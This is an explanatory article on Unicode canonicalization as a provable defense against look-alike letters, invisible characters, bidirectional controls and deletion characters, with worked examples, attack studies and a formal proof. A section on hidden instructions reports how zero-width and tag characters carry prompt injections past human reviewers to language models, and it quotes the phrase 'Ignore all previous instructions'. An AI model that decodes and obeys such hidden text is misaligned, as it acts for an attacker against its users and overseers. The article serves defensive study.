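# Unicode canonicalization as a provable defense against look-alike and invisible characters

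## How strings that look the same can differ in code

Unicode canonicalization is a defense for software that takes in text. Before the software does anything else with a string, a fixed procedure rewrites it to a standard form, so that many different encodings of what looks like the same text become one. This is needed because Unicode, the character standard behind nearly all digital text, contains letters that look like other letters, invisible characters, and controls that change the order in which text appears. Anyone can use these to write a string that a person reads as "pay" and a program processes as something else. That difference can change the output of a spam filter, a translation system or a language model.

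### From the keyboard to the screen

A computer stores the word "pay" as three numbers. Unicode assigns a number, called a code point, to every character. Code points are written in base sixteen after the prefix "U+", so p is U+0070, a is U+0061, and y is U+0079. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and version 18.0 brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808 (Unicode Consortium, *Announcing the Unicode® Standard, Version 18.0*, 2026).

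To store or send the word, the computer turns each code point into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The web usually uses UTF-8, which encodes each code point in one to four bytes. Plain English letters take one byte each, so "pay" becomes 70 61 79 in hexadecimal. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and the zero-width space takes three.

A code point is a number, and its shape on screen comes from a font, which is a collection of drawings called glyphs. *The Unicode® Standard*, the Unicode Consortium's technical introduction for newcomers, gives a simple description in which display software uses the code point as an index to find the matching image, then draws it. In practice, code points and glyphs don't always match one to one. A font may draw f and i together as a single glyph, and an Arabic letter changes shape with its position in the word. The letter ü has two legitimate encodings,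 either U+00FC alone or a plain u (U+0075) followed by a separate pair of dots (U+0308), and a correct display draws both the same way. Two strings can therefore look alike but differ in code without any attacker involved.

Most of the trouble, though, comes from letters that look alike but belong to different scripts. A script, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Greek, is a set of letters that people use together to write one or more languages. Unicode encodes a letter once within a script, so English, French and German share the same Y (U+0059), but it encodes letters from different scripts separately even when they look identical. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο (omicron) each have their own code point, and most fonts draw them with little or no visible difference.

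The Unicode Consortium deliberately gave the three letters separate codes. *General Structure*, a chapter of its standard, explains that they belong to different scripts and that many older encodings already distinguished them, so merging them would have broken conversion to and from existing text. Merging look-alikes would also have complicated conversion between upper and lower case. For example, three different capital letters look like a D with a bar through it, but each has its own lower-case form. The look-alikes are permanent, because the Consortium's stability rules forbid it to remove a character or give it a new number.

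### From the keyboard to the model

A language model that takes text as input receives numbers, not an image of the text. *Back to Bytes* (2025) describes how the code points become bytes, a program called a tokenizer turns the bytes into a sequence of ID numbers, and each ID selects a row from a table of values that the model learned in training. Those rows are the model's input. Each ID stands for a chunk of text called a token, and the full list of available tokens is the vocabulary, which *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) defines as a finite set of byte spans.

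Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral, and the widely used o200k_base, as variants of this method. A frequent English word such as "pay" normally becomes a single token.

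Replacing the middle letter with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) changes the bytes to 70 D0 B0 79. Ordinary text almost never contains that sequence, so the procedure is unlikely to have learned a merge that covers it, and the tokenizer falls back on smaller pieces. These can be smaller than a letter. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a word in which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models splits the Ukrainian letter ґ (bytes D2 91) into two one-byte tokens. Older tokenizers with a fixed dictionary substitute a generic "unknown" token for anything the dictionary lacks.

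In both designs the model receives different values. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports an earlier finding that altering 10% of characters changes the tokenization 70% of the time. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which used Cyrillic letters to slip machine-written text past a detector, puts the effect down to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. (The detector was built on RoBERTa, whose tokenizer works on bytes and has little need of an unknown token, so "rare" is probably the better half of that explanation.)

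Display software and a model's tokenizer apply different rules to the same bytes. Display software obeys control characters, shows nothing for invisible ones, and takes character shapes from whatever font is available. A tokenizer does none of this and, unless the text is cleaned first, processes every byte in stored order.

### Four kinds of perturbation

In his Cambridge thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) built a family of attacks that exploit this gap. The relevant chapter grew out of *Bad Characters*, a 2022 paper with Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot. The chapter defines an imperceptible perturbation as a change to a string's encoding that either leaves its display unchanged or alters it too subtly for an average reader to notice in common fonts. It sorts these changes into four classes, illustrated below with strings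 that can all appear on screen as "pay".

| Kind | Code points in stored order | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 | 70 61 79 |
| Invisible character | U+0070 U+0061 U+200B U+0079 | 70 61 E2 80 8B 79 |
| Homoglyph | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 | 70 D0 B0 79 |
| Reordering | U+202E U+0079 U+0061 U+0070 U+202C | E2 80 AE 79 61 70 E2 80 AC |
| Deletion | U+0070 U+0078 U+0008 U+0061 U+0079 | 70 78 08 61 79 |

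An invisible character is a valid character that normally renders as nothing. The example uses the zero-width space (U+200B), which is meant to mark where a line may break. A character missing from the font does not qualify, because most displays draw a small box in its place. Boucher put 1,000 invisible characters into the chapter's two-word title as a demonstration.

A homoglyph is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another character with a different code point. Whether two characters are homoglyphs depends on the font, and both can come from the same script. For example, a lower-case l and a capital I are hard to tell apart in many typefaces. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) includes data on confusables, which are characters and strings that people are likely to mistake for one another.

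Reordering makes text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored. Unicode text is stored in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type it. Hebrew and Arabic are read from right to left, so display software works out the visible order using a published procedure called the Bidirectional Algorithm. Its automatic rules sometimes fail on text that mixes directions, so Unicode also supplies bidirectional controls, invisible characters that set the direction manually. In the table, U+202E forces the characters after it to run right to left and U+202C ends the effect, so the stored letters "yap" appear as "pay". The thesis gives a more serious example, in which the stored digits of an account number, 4321, appear on screen as 1234, but a translation system passes on 4321. Both are plausible account numbers, so neither looks wrong.

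A deletion uses a control character that erases a neighboring character. For example, if a string contains an x followed by a backspace (U+0008), a display that applies the backspace shows neither. Delete and carriage return are in the same class, and all three characters date from teletype machines and punched tape. Boucher considers deletions harder to use in practice because most systems drop the erased text when someone copies it, so the attacker generally has to submit the raw string directly.

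An attacker can make almost any number of these changes without a reader seeing them. A thousand zero-width spaces are as hard to see as one, whereas an attacker who alters pixels in a photograph has to stop before the noise becomes visible.

### Look-alike domains and hidden characters in spam

People exploited these resemblances long before language models existed. The earliest case Boucher found dates from July 2000, when somebody collected PayPal passwords through a domain name that replaced the final l with a capital I. That trick needed only the English alphabet. More tricks became possible once internet standards bodies set out to allow domain names in other alphabets, a change that served the many people who do not write in English.

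Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described the problem in *The Homograph Attack* while the new system was still under discussion. A shorter version of the article appeared in Communications of the ACM in 2002. They observed that the Russian letters а, е, р and у are indistinguishable from English ones, and they registered a "microsoft" domain with a Russian с and о to prove the point. They thought a ban on names that mix alphabets would be too blunt because it would block useful names. The alternatives they suggested included a map of identical letters that a browser could use to check whether a requested name collides with a registered one, which is close to the idea behind canonicalization.

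When a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list described the flaw in February 2005, Opera said its implementation was correct and would not change, while Mozilla pointed users to a setting that turned off international domain names. Browsers later began to show suspicious names in Punycode, a plain-ASCII spelling that makes the substitution obvious. For example, "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters becomes "xn--pypl-53dc".

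In April 2017 Xudong Zheng, a security enthusiast, registered a look-alike of Apple's domain made entirely of Cyrillic letters. Chrome, Firefox and Opera did not flag it, according to Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017). A rule against mixing scripts could not have caught the name, because it used only one. In October 2026, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Two Characters Can Bypass Chromium's Phishing Defenses, Researchers Find*, reported two more characters that get look-alike domains past the checks in Chromium, the code on which Chrome and Edge run. Antipov (2026), in *Кириллическая «ө» и хаусанская «ƙ» научили фишеров обманывать Chrome и Edge*, identifies them as the Cyrillic ө and the Hausa letter ƙ. The ƙ belongs to the Latin script, so a test for foreign scripts would miss it.

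Invisible characters have their own history in email. Developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed in 2018 how to handle zero-width characters that had turned up in extortion messages. Late that year the security company Avanan found phishing emails that hid such characters inside malicious links and so got past the checks in Microsoft's Office 365, an episode that *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes. Scammers have also used bidirectional controls to disguise file extensions and spread malware. With version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium added advice on making misused variation selectors visible, citing research in which sequences of these invisible characters served to attack AI applications. (A variation selector normally picks one drawn form of the character before it.)

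### One standard form, and what a guarantee is

The browser checks mostly caught tricks that somebody had already demonstrated. Canonicalization instead starts with a rule for which strings should count as the same. An address book does something similar when it strips spaces, dashes and brackets from phone numbers so that it compares only the digits. A canonicalizer that handled all four kinds of perturbation correctly would turn every string in the table above into 70 61 79 before the tokenizer ran, so the model would process one input instead of five.

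Canonicalization matters as a defense because it can support a provable claim. Researchers usually evaluate a defense by running a collection of attacks and reporting a score for how often the system still answers correctly. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, call this an empirical claim. They point out that one new successful attack does not refute it, since a score of, say, 90% already allows for failures. The score also doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack, and an attacker will look for those inputs.

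A robustness guarantee is a statement about every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A single counterexample inside the set refutes it. *CluCERT* (2025) states a typical one for a text classifier $f$ and a sentence $w$:

$$f(w') = f(w) \quad \text{for every } w' \text{ with } \|w - w'\|_0 \le d$$

The expression on the right counts the tokens that differ between the two sentences. Any attack that changes at most $d$ tokens leaves the classifier's answer the same.

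A limit on the number of changes suits word swaps but not invisible characters, because an attacker can insert as many as the system will accept, and each insertion also shifts the tokens after it. Canonicalization instead guarantees the same answer for all strings that it rewrites to the same standard form, however many edits separate them. The guarantee does not cover look-alikes that the rewriting fails to merge. The shared answer can also be wrong. If a filter misclassifies the plain word "pay", it will make the same mistake on every disguised version that is rewritten to "pay".

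## What these characters do to working text systems

Most of the text systems that researchers tested in 2021 handled these characters badly. The founding study of the subject, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), tested all four kinds of perturbation on eight models and degraded every model with at most five changes per text. *Fall of Giants* had attacked commercial text services two months earlier, but only with zero-width characters. *Bad Characters* appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

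### How the attack finds its changes

Three of the eight models were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translator, and Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is. The other five were open models that anyone could download. Facebook supplied an English-to-French translator and a textual entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. IBM supplied a toxicity classifier. Two came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. One tags names in a text, such as those of people and places, and the other labels the emotion in a sentence.

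The attacker in these experiments could send a model any amount of text and read its output, but had no access to its internals. Anyone with an account on a commercial service has the same access. For a model $f$, original text $x$ and perturbation $p$, an untargeted attack succeeds when $f(p(x)) \neq f(x)$, while a targeted attack succeeds only when $f(p(x)) = t$, where $t$ is an answer the attacker chose beforehand.

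The team repeated each experiment with a limit of zero to five changes. One change meant one inserted invisible character, one letter swapped for a look-alike, or one extra character followed by a backspace. For reorderings, one change meant storing two neighboring characters in the wrong order and surrounding them with ten control characters that made them display in the right order.

Without access to the model's internals, an attacker can't calculate which placement will do the most damage. Boucher and colleagues therefore searched by trial and error, using differential evolution. The program starts from a set of random placements. To make a new candidate, it takes one placement, shifts it by a scaled difference between two others, and runs the model on the result. If the candidate moves the output further from the original answer than the placement it competes with does, it replaces that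 placement. They stopped after at most ten rounds, so an attacker who ran more would probably do more damage than they reported.

### Results by task

The table shows the damage to the Facebook translator's output for one sentence the team gave it. A raised dot marks each invisible character, and BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a reference version.

| Changes | Input | BLEU | French output |
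|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | And I think about my father. | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | And I think a·bout my father. | 19.3 | Something about a *bout de course*, roughly the end of the line |
| 2 | And I think· about my fat·her. | 12.4 | A worry about "my fatty mass" |
| 3 | An·d I thi·nk about my f·ather. | 1.9 | A remark about not confusing one person's soul with another's |
| 4 | An·d· I think a·bout ·my father. | 1.9 | The word "parent" over and over |
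| 5 | And· I thi·nk· ·about my fathe·r. | 0.9 | "Et" (and) dozens of times |

The first two errors can be traced to hidden characters that split words. One cuts "about" into "a" and "bout", which is also a French word, and another cuts "father" into "fat" and "her". After that, the output has little to do with the input. Beyond this one example, the team attacked 500 test sentences, and translation quality fell as the number of changes rose for all four kinds of perturbation. A separate search found changes that at least doubled the translator's running time, which an attacker could use to overload a hosted service.

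The commercial translators charge per request, so the team tested only 20 sentences on each. Perturbations found by searching on Google's service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, so an attacker can prepare a text on one system and use it against another. Replacing a single letter was sometimes enough to corrupt a translation. Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal", but when the team replaced one Latin a with its Cyrillic look-alike, it returned "папа", Russian for "dad".

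The team tried to get 250 abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions past IBM's toxicity classifier. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions degraded its performance by up to 75%. For example, "You are a coward and a fool" scored 96.8% toxic as written and 8.2% with five deletions hidden in it. Perspective API was also vulnerable in a test on 50 comments.

The other three tasks had targeted attacks, and their headline figures need careful reading. With five changes, the attack on the entailment model produced the chosen answer in up to 80.0% of attempts. But the attack targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the one the model already gave, so a third of the attempts succeeded with no changes at all. Excluding those, the attack still forced a different answer about 70% of the time. Hiding the model's confidence scores and showing the attacker only the final label made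 almost no difference, with the overall success rate reaching 79.6%.

The attack on the emotion model reached a success rate of 79.2% with six possible labels, or about 75% after the same correction. The name-tagging model had the highest rate, 90.2%, but also the most lenient test, because an attack counted as successful if at least one token in the output received the chosen label. A sentence that already contained a person's name would pass for "person" without any changes.

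The paper also compares its method with five older attacks that misspell words or swap in synonyms. With ten changes, the imperceptible perturbations damaged the entailment model about as much as the visible ones did, but a reader could have spotted the misspellings.

### What happens in the tokenizer

Most of this damage starts during tokenization, before the model itself runs. An invisible character between two words adds a token that may not be in the vocabulary, in which case an older tokenizer replaces it with "unknown" and leaves the words on either side intact. Inside a word, the same character also splits the word into shorter pieces, as it did with "father".

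If the vocabulary has a token containing the homoglyph, the model uses that token's embedding, its row of learned values. These values are likely to be poor because the token is rare and appeared in few training examples. If the vocabulary has no such token, the result is "unknown" again.

The control characters that reorder or delete text disturb the tokenizer the same way other invisible characters do. The model also receives reordered letters in their stored order, along with any letter that a backspace erases on screen.

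Rare and broken tokens are enough to make a model fail, even without unknown tokens. The entailment model also failed, though its byte-based RoBERTa tokenizer hardly ever produces an unknown token. In the paper's example for this task, five zero-width spaces cut the score for "contradiction" from 99.8% to 0.3%.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight models: IBM's toxicity classifier, the name tagger and the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggested that either the training data had contained such characters or the tokenizers ignored them. The second explanation is almost certainly right, because all three models descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Before splitting the text, BERT's standard tokenizer deletes control and formatting characters, including the zero-width ones, which is in effect one step of canonicalization.

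The same step explains why the other three kinds of perturbation still worked on them. Deleting a backspace leaves the extra letter in the text, and deleting a direction control leaves the letters in the wrong order. A Cyrillic а is an ordinary letter, so a tokenizer doesn't delete it.

The search also tends to find the words that matter most. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the method to automated fact-checking, where a system retrieves evidence and then judges a claim against it. The perturbations often altered names and main verbs in the evidence, which connect it to the claim. This misled the model that judges the claim and indirectly disrupted retrieval.

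### What has changed since 2021

In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 zero-width joiners added returned none. A zero-width joiner is an invisible character used to connect the characters on either side of it when text is displayed. The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies before publishing. Google's search engine has since partly improved.

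Two years later, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, put altered copies of 100 Simple Wikipedia articles on their own website, asked Google and Bing to index them, and searched for the plain titles. Google usually found the pages that contained zero-width joiners or non-joiners, but it did not handle zero-width spaces, homoglyphs, reorderings or deletions. The 2021 demonstration had used the zero-width joiner, so Google may have fixed only the reported case. Bing showed little sign of any defense, though it had indexed so few of the pages that its results are noisier.

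The study also describes how a fraudster could exploit the gap. The fraudster publishes pages praising an unproven drug, invisibly altering the drug's name in the same way each time, and then posts the altered name on social media. Anyone who copies that name into a search box gets the fraudster's pages, because no other pages contain that exact string.

Chatbots with web search had the same weakness. When the team gave article titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, homoglyphs and reversed text almost always changed which sources it cited, while the other perturbations did so less than half as often. Google's Bard showed the same pattern at slightly higher rates. The perturbations affected every letter of the title, and the program picked homoglyphs at random, so an attentive reader might have noticed some of the changes.

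The 2021 experiments found a weakness in Perspective API, a tool on which many other results depend. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research on language models and online speech. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to check whether Google ever fixed the weakness.

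The "paypal" error is five years old, so it is weak evidence about Google Translate today. But anyone who still runs the same files for the five open models should get the same failures.

### Hidden instructions for language models

Besides corrupting visible text, as in the attacks above, an attacker can use invisible characters to add text that a person can't see. Some sequences of these characters spell out a message, and a language model that decodes it may treat it as an instruction. An email or web page could carry such a message past a human reviewer to an AI assistant. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the instruction comes from content that the assistant was only supposed to process.

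*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often this works. Each of its 30 trivia questions had a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. The hidden text used either zero-width characters or tag characters, which are invisible, largely obsolete Unicode characters that mirror the basic English ones. The model received either no hint about the hidden text or one of three increasingly strong hints, the strongest of which combined full decoding rules with an aggressive instruction. In some runs, the model also had a tool for running Python code. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 graded outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

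| Model | No tool | With code tool | Zero-width text | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The first two columns of percentages combine both ways of hiding the text, and the last two combine the runs with and without the tool. The tool made the largest difference. A model that has to work out the message from its tokens mostly fails, but one that can run code can convert the characters with a short program, and most of the compliant answers in the tool runs included one.

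The two companies' models also differed in which hidden text they could decode. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed every tag-character instruction and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers or training data explain this but did not inspect either. An attacker who doesn't know which model will process a document can include the instruction in both encodings, so a defense that removes only one leaves some models exposed.

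The percentages in the table overstate the danger from an ordinary document. Three of the four conditions gave the model a hint, and an attacker who controls only a web page or an email normally can't add one to the model's own instructions. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. The high figures apply to systems where an attacker can also influence the prompt, for example through a plug-in's description.

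The effect of the instruction's wording was less predictable. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, perhaps because they were trained to resist that phrase, but raised it in Claude Sonnet 4 from 43.7% to 59.6%. Newer models have since replaced all five tested models, and their compliance rates could be quite different. A filter that removes the characters before the model receives them would not depend on the model or the wording, and Graves considers this the most robust defense.

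### Invisible characters in phishing mail

Scammers were using tag characters on a large scale by February 2026, but not to give instructions to AI systems. Microsoft (2026) found the campaign by accident, using a rule written to detect hidden AI instructions in email. At first the rule also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After Microsoft's researchers excluded the flags, the rule matched roughly 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

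Weekday volumes then ran between 1 million and 2.37 million messages, peaking on February 26. Microsoft also reports a high of over 2.3 million on February 11, but that figure comes from a chart covering only about the first week. By late March the volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and heavy use of the technique ended after May 15. Sending almost stopped every weekend, as expected from scheduled bulk mail.

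The sampled messages advertised business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so a filter that searches for the exact word misses it. Many modern spam filters use a language model instead of a word list, but the trick can affect those too, since the tokenizer may produce "fun", a rare token and "ding" instead of one familiar token. This is the attack from *Bad Characters*, limited to one inserted character per word and without a search for the best position.

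The evasion doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Over 99% of the messages triggered defenses that did not rely on spotting the tag characters, such as checks on links and the sender's reputation, and a step that reads the text from an image of the message. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* reports that the evasion failed and that tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that they give the sender away.

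That conclusion is fair for Microsoft's mail filter as a whole, but the 99% figure reflects many defenses combined, and Microsoft does not report how its text classifiers would have done on their own. The filter can block a message because of its sender's bad reputation even if the wording got past every language model. A smaller mail provider, or a company that runs only a text classifier, may have no such backup. Even at Microsoft, the remaining 1% could have been more than 20,000 messages on the busiest day.

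The scammers sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform with its own message screening. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique and that messages with invisible characters received the same verdict as the plain versions, which is the property canonicalization aims to guarantee. If ActiveCampaign's screening already worked that way in February, it would have let the loan offers through even without the invisible characters.

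## Why a single canonical form gives a guarantee

ActiveCampaign said, based on testing, that its screening gave disguised messages the same verdict as plain ones. A canonicalizer makes it possible to prove the same property for untested messages.

Write $c$ for the canonicalizer and $f$ for everything that runs after it, including the tokenizer and the model, so that the system's answer to a string $x$ is $f(c(x))$. Write $P(x)$ for the permitted perturbations of $x$, meaning all the altered versions that the defense is supposed to withstand, along with $x$ itself. The central result is:

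$$\text{If } c(x') = c(x) \text{ for every } x' \in P(x), \text{ then } f(c(x')) = f(c(x)) \text{ for every } x' \in P(x).$$

For any $x'$ in $P(x)$, $c(x')$ and $c(x)$ are by assumption the same string, code point for code point. A function returns the same output for the same input, so $f(c(x'))$ equals $f(c(x))$.

This argument holds for any $f$, whether $f$ is a short list of spam rules or a huge language model. It still holds if the owner retrains $f$ or the attacker has a complete copy of $f$, and it holds for any number of changes.

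The proof requires $f$ to depend only on $c(x)$, which a real system can violate in several ways, including through its tokenizer. A tokenizer normally turns each string into exactly one token sequence, which *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the canonical tokenization. But the same string can be split into tokens in many other ways, and Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) note in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that models can then behave differently on byte-identical prompts. So $f$ has to include one fixed tokenizer, and an attacker who can submit token IDs directly bypasses the defense.

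Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the guarantee applies to the probability of each reply, and two identical prompts can still produce different replies. If the program passes the model the original string or a screenshot along with the canonical text, two disguises of the same message may reach the model as different inputs.

The hard part is establishing the assumption that $c(x') = c(x)$. This requires examining the canonicalizer, a fairly short program with some lookup tables, instead of a model with billions of learned values. The check still takes care, because a canonicalizer that runs its steps in the wrong order can fail to merge two strings even if each step is correct on its own.

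### The disguises of "paypal"

Suppose an attacker can replace p, a and y in "paypal" with their Cyrillic look-alikes р, а and у, but not the l. Five of the six letters then have two versions each, which gives $2^5 = 32$ spellings. With the proof, we don't have to check each one separately.

The attacker can also insert up to three invisible characters, each a zero-width space, a zero-width non-joiner or a zero-width joiner. They can go in any of the word's seven gaps (five between letters and one at each end), and a gap can hold more than one. There are $\binom{k+6}{6}$ ways to distribute $k$ insertions over the gaps and $3^k$ ways to choose the characters.

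| Insertions | Ways to place them | Choices of characters | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 28 | 9 | 252 |
| 3 | 84 | 27 | 2,268 |
| Total | | | 2,542 |

Each of the 32 spellings can have any of the 2,542 patterns, so there are 81,344 strings in all, including the original.

A canonicalizer can delete the three invisible characters and then replace the three Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. The deletion leaves six letters in their original order, whatever the attacker inserted, and the replacement makes any Cyrillic ones Latin. All 81,344 strings therefore become "paypal", so a single model call gives the answer for all of them.

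Without the canonicalizer, checking every version would take 81,344 model calls, or about 14 minutes at a hundredth of a second per call. A message with two such words has 6.6 billion versions, which would take about two years to check. With exactly ten insertions instead of up to three, the word "paypal" alone has more than 15 billion versions. If the number of insertions is unlimited, checking them one by one never ends, but the argument in the previous paragraph still holds.

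The closest precedent for text is *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), which deals with typos. It lets an attacker make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule, and the movie reviews in one test set averaged about $10^{97}$. Before the text reaches the model, a fixed function replaces each word, misspelled or not, with a representative of a group of similar words.

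Their function doesn't always reduce a text to a single form. In the more accurate of its two variants, all versions of a text collapsed into one for 66% of the movie reviews, but for only 25% of the examples in a textual entailment dataset. Most texts in both datasets had fewer than nine forms, though, so the team could run the model on every form and see whether any of them changed the answer. When a canonicalizer merges most disguises but not all, the guarantee is no longer automatic, but a few model calls can check whether it holds for a given text.

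### Accuracy under attack

Researchers measure worst-case performance with robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a system gives the right answer on every permitted perturbation. For a system $g$, inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$, it is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{rob}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' \in P(x)} \mathbf{1}[g(x') = y]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is usually very hard to compute, because the minimum runs over every perturbation. An attack that searches only some of them gives an upper bound, which may be far too optimistic.

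If $g(x) = f(c(x))$ and $c$ merges all of $P(x)$, then $g(x')$ is the same for every $x'$. The minimum is just the value at $x$, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{acc}_{\text{rob}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(c(x)) = y]\big].$$

When $f$ runs after the canonicalizer $c$, its accuracy under the worst permitted attack equals its accuracy on clean text, so an ordinary test on untampered text measures both. The test has to include $c$, because $f$ alone may do better or worse on clean text.

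A recent experiment matched the formula's prediction. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and tested it on 520 prompts. They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the five categories. The classifier scored 0.496 on untampered text. Swapping in look-alike letters lowered the score to 0.477 and changed 5.5% of the predictions. When the team converted Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes back to Latin before classifying the text, the score returned to 0.496 and none of the predictions changed.

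Górski and colleagues' canonicalizer did not fully reverse leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, and 2.4% of predictions still changed. By design, it left stripped accents alone, and 2.6% of predictions changed with or without the defense. As they point out, the canonicalizer was reversing changes they had made. With the defense, look-alike swaps changed no predictions, which confirms that the code handled those particular swaps but is no evidence about a letter missing from its table.

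The experiment also illustrates the theorem's most important limit. The theorem proves that the output does not change, but whether the output is correct depends on $f$. Canonicalization left the macro F1 unchanged at 0.496, which is a mediocre score.

### Attacks as steps on a graph

The proof also does not establish that $P(x)$ contains everything a reader would overlook. The "paypal" example left out the Cyrillic palochka (ӏ), which looks like an l and replaced the l in the fake Apple domain of 2017. A canonicalizer built only for the 81,344 strings would let the palochka through, and the theorem would still hold.

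Research on images has the same difficulty. Defenses there usually permit any change below a certain numerical size. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe this limit as a crude proxy for what people fail to notice. They propose using a relation, which is a set of pairs, to specify which inputs should count as alike.

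*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) works out what a defense must do when the attacker's options take this form. The paper studies software that identifies programmers from their coding style. An attacker can fool this software by rewriting a program without changing what it does, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop.

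A pair $(x, z)$ is in the relation $\mathcal{R}$ if the attacker can turn $x$ into $z$ in one step. For Unicode, one step might replace a Latin a with a Cyrillic а or insert a zero-width space. The attacker can take any number of steps, so the permitted set contains everything reachable from $x$.

The possible inputs form a graph, with a dot for each input and an arrow for each step. The graph divides into components, which are groups of dots connected by arrows, ignoring direction. Wang and colleagues show that a classifier is robust at every input in a component if and only if it gives all of those inputs the same label.

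If all members of a component have the same label, an attacker who starts inside it can't change the answer, because the attacker can never leave the component. Conversely, suppose two inputs in a component have different labels. Along a path of arrows between them, ignoring the arrows' direction, the label must change between two neighbors. An arrow joins those neighbors, so the attacker can turn one into the other in a single step and change the answer.

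A canonicalizer can therefore choose one member of each component and map all the others to it. This discards information, but any classifier that is robust at every input has to ignore the same information, however its designers make it robust.

Wang and colleagues' method, normalize-and-predict, rewrites programs to a normal form both when training the classifier and when using it, so the classifier learns from the same kind of input it will later receive. But *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, reports that normalizing the training data removed useful attack examples, while normalizing only during use was an effective defense. The invariance theorem holds either way, since training affects only how good $f$ is.

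The test data for normalize-and-predict were 1,632 C++ programs by 204 authors. The table shows how often a neural network and an adversarially trained version of it named the right author. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers.

| Test | No defense | Adversarial training | Normalize-and-predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched programs | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
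| 35 rewrites that the normalizer handles | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| All 42 rewrites | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the 7 rewrites it doesn't handle | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

With a perfect normalizer, the first two figures in the last column would be equal. They differ by five points because the team's normalizer is approximate. A component can grow exponentially with the number of rewrites, so finding the exact normal form of a program can take too long. The team instead applied simplifying rewrites until none were left. Canonicalizing Unicode is easier in cases like "paypal", where the canonicalizer can delete or replace each character independently, without searching through alternatives.

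In the last row, the attacker knew about the defense and used only rewrites outside the relation, which the normalizer does not undo. Accuracy fell to 49.9%, which is still higher than the undefended model's, probably because the attacker had fewer rewrites to work with.

Adversarial training did much worse, partly because it works best when each training example is the most damaging one possible. Wang and colleagues prove that finding this example is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. The team settled for a weaker attack during training, which still took more than 20 days, compared with less than 12 hours to normalize the whole dataset.

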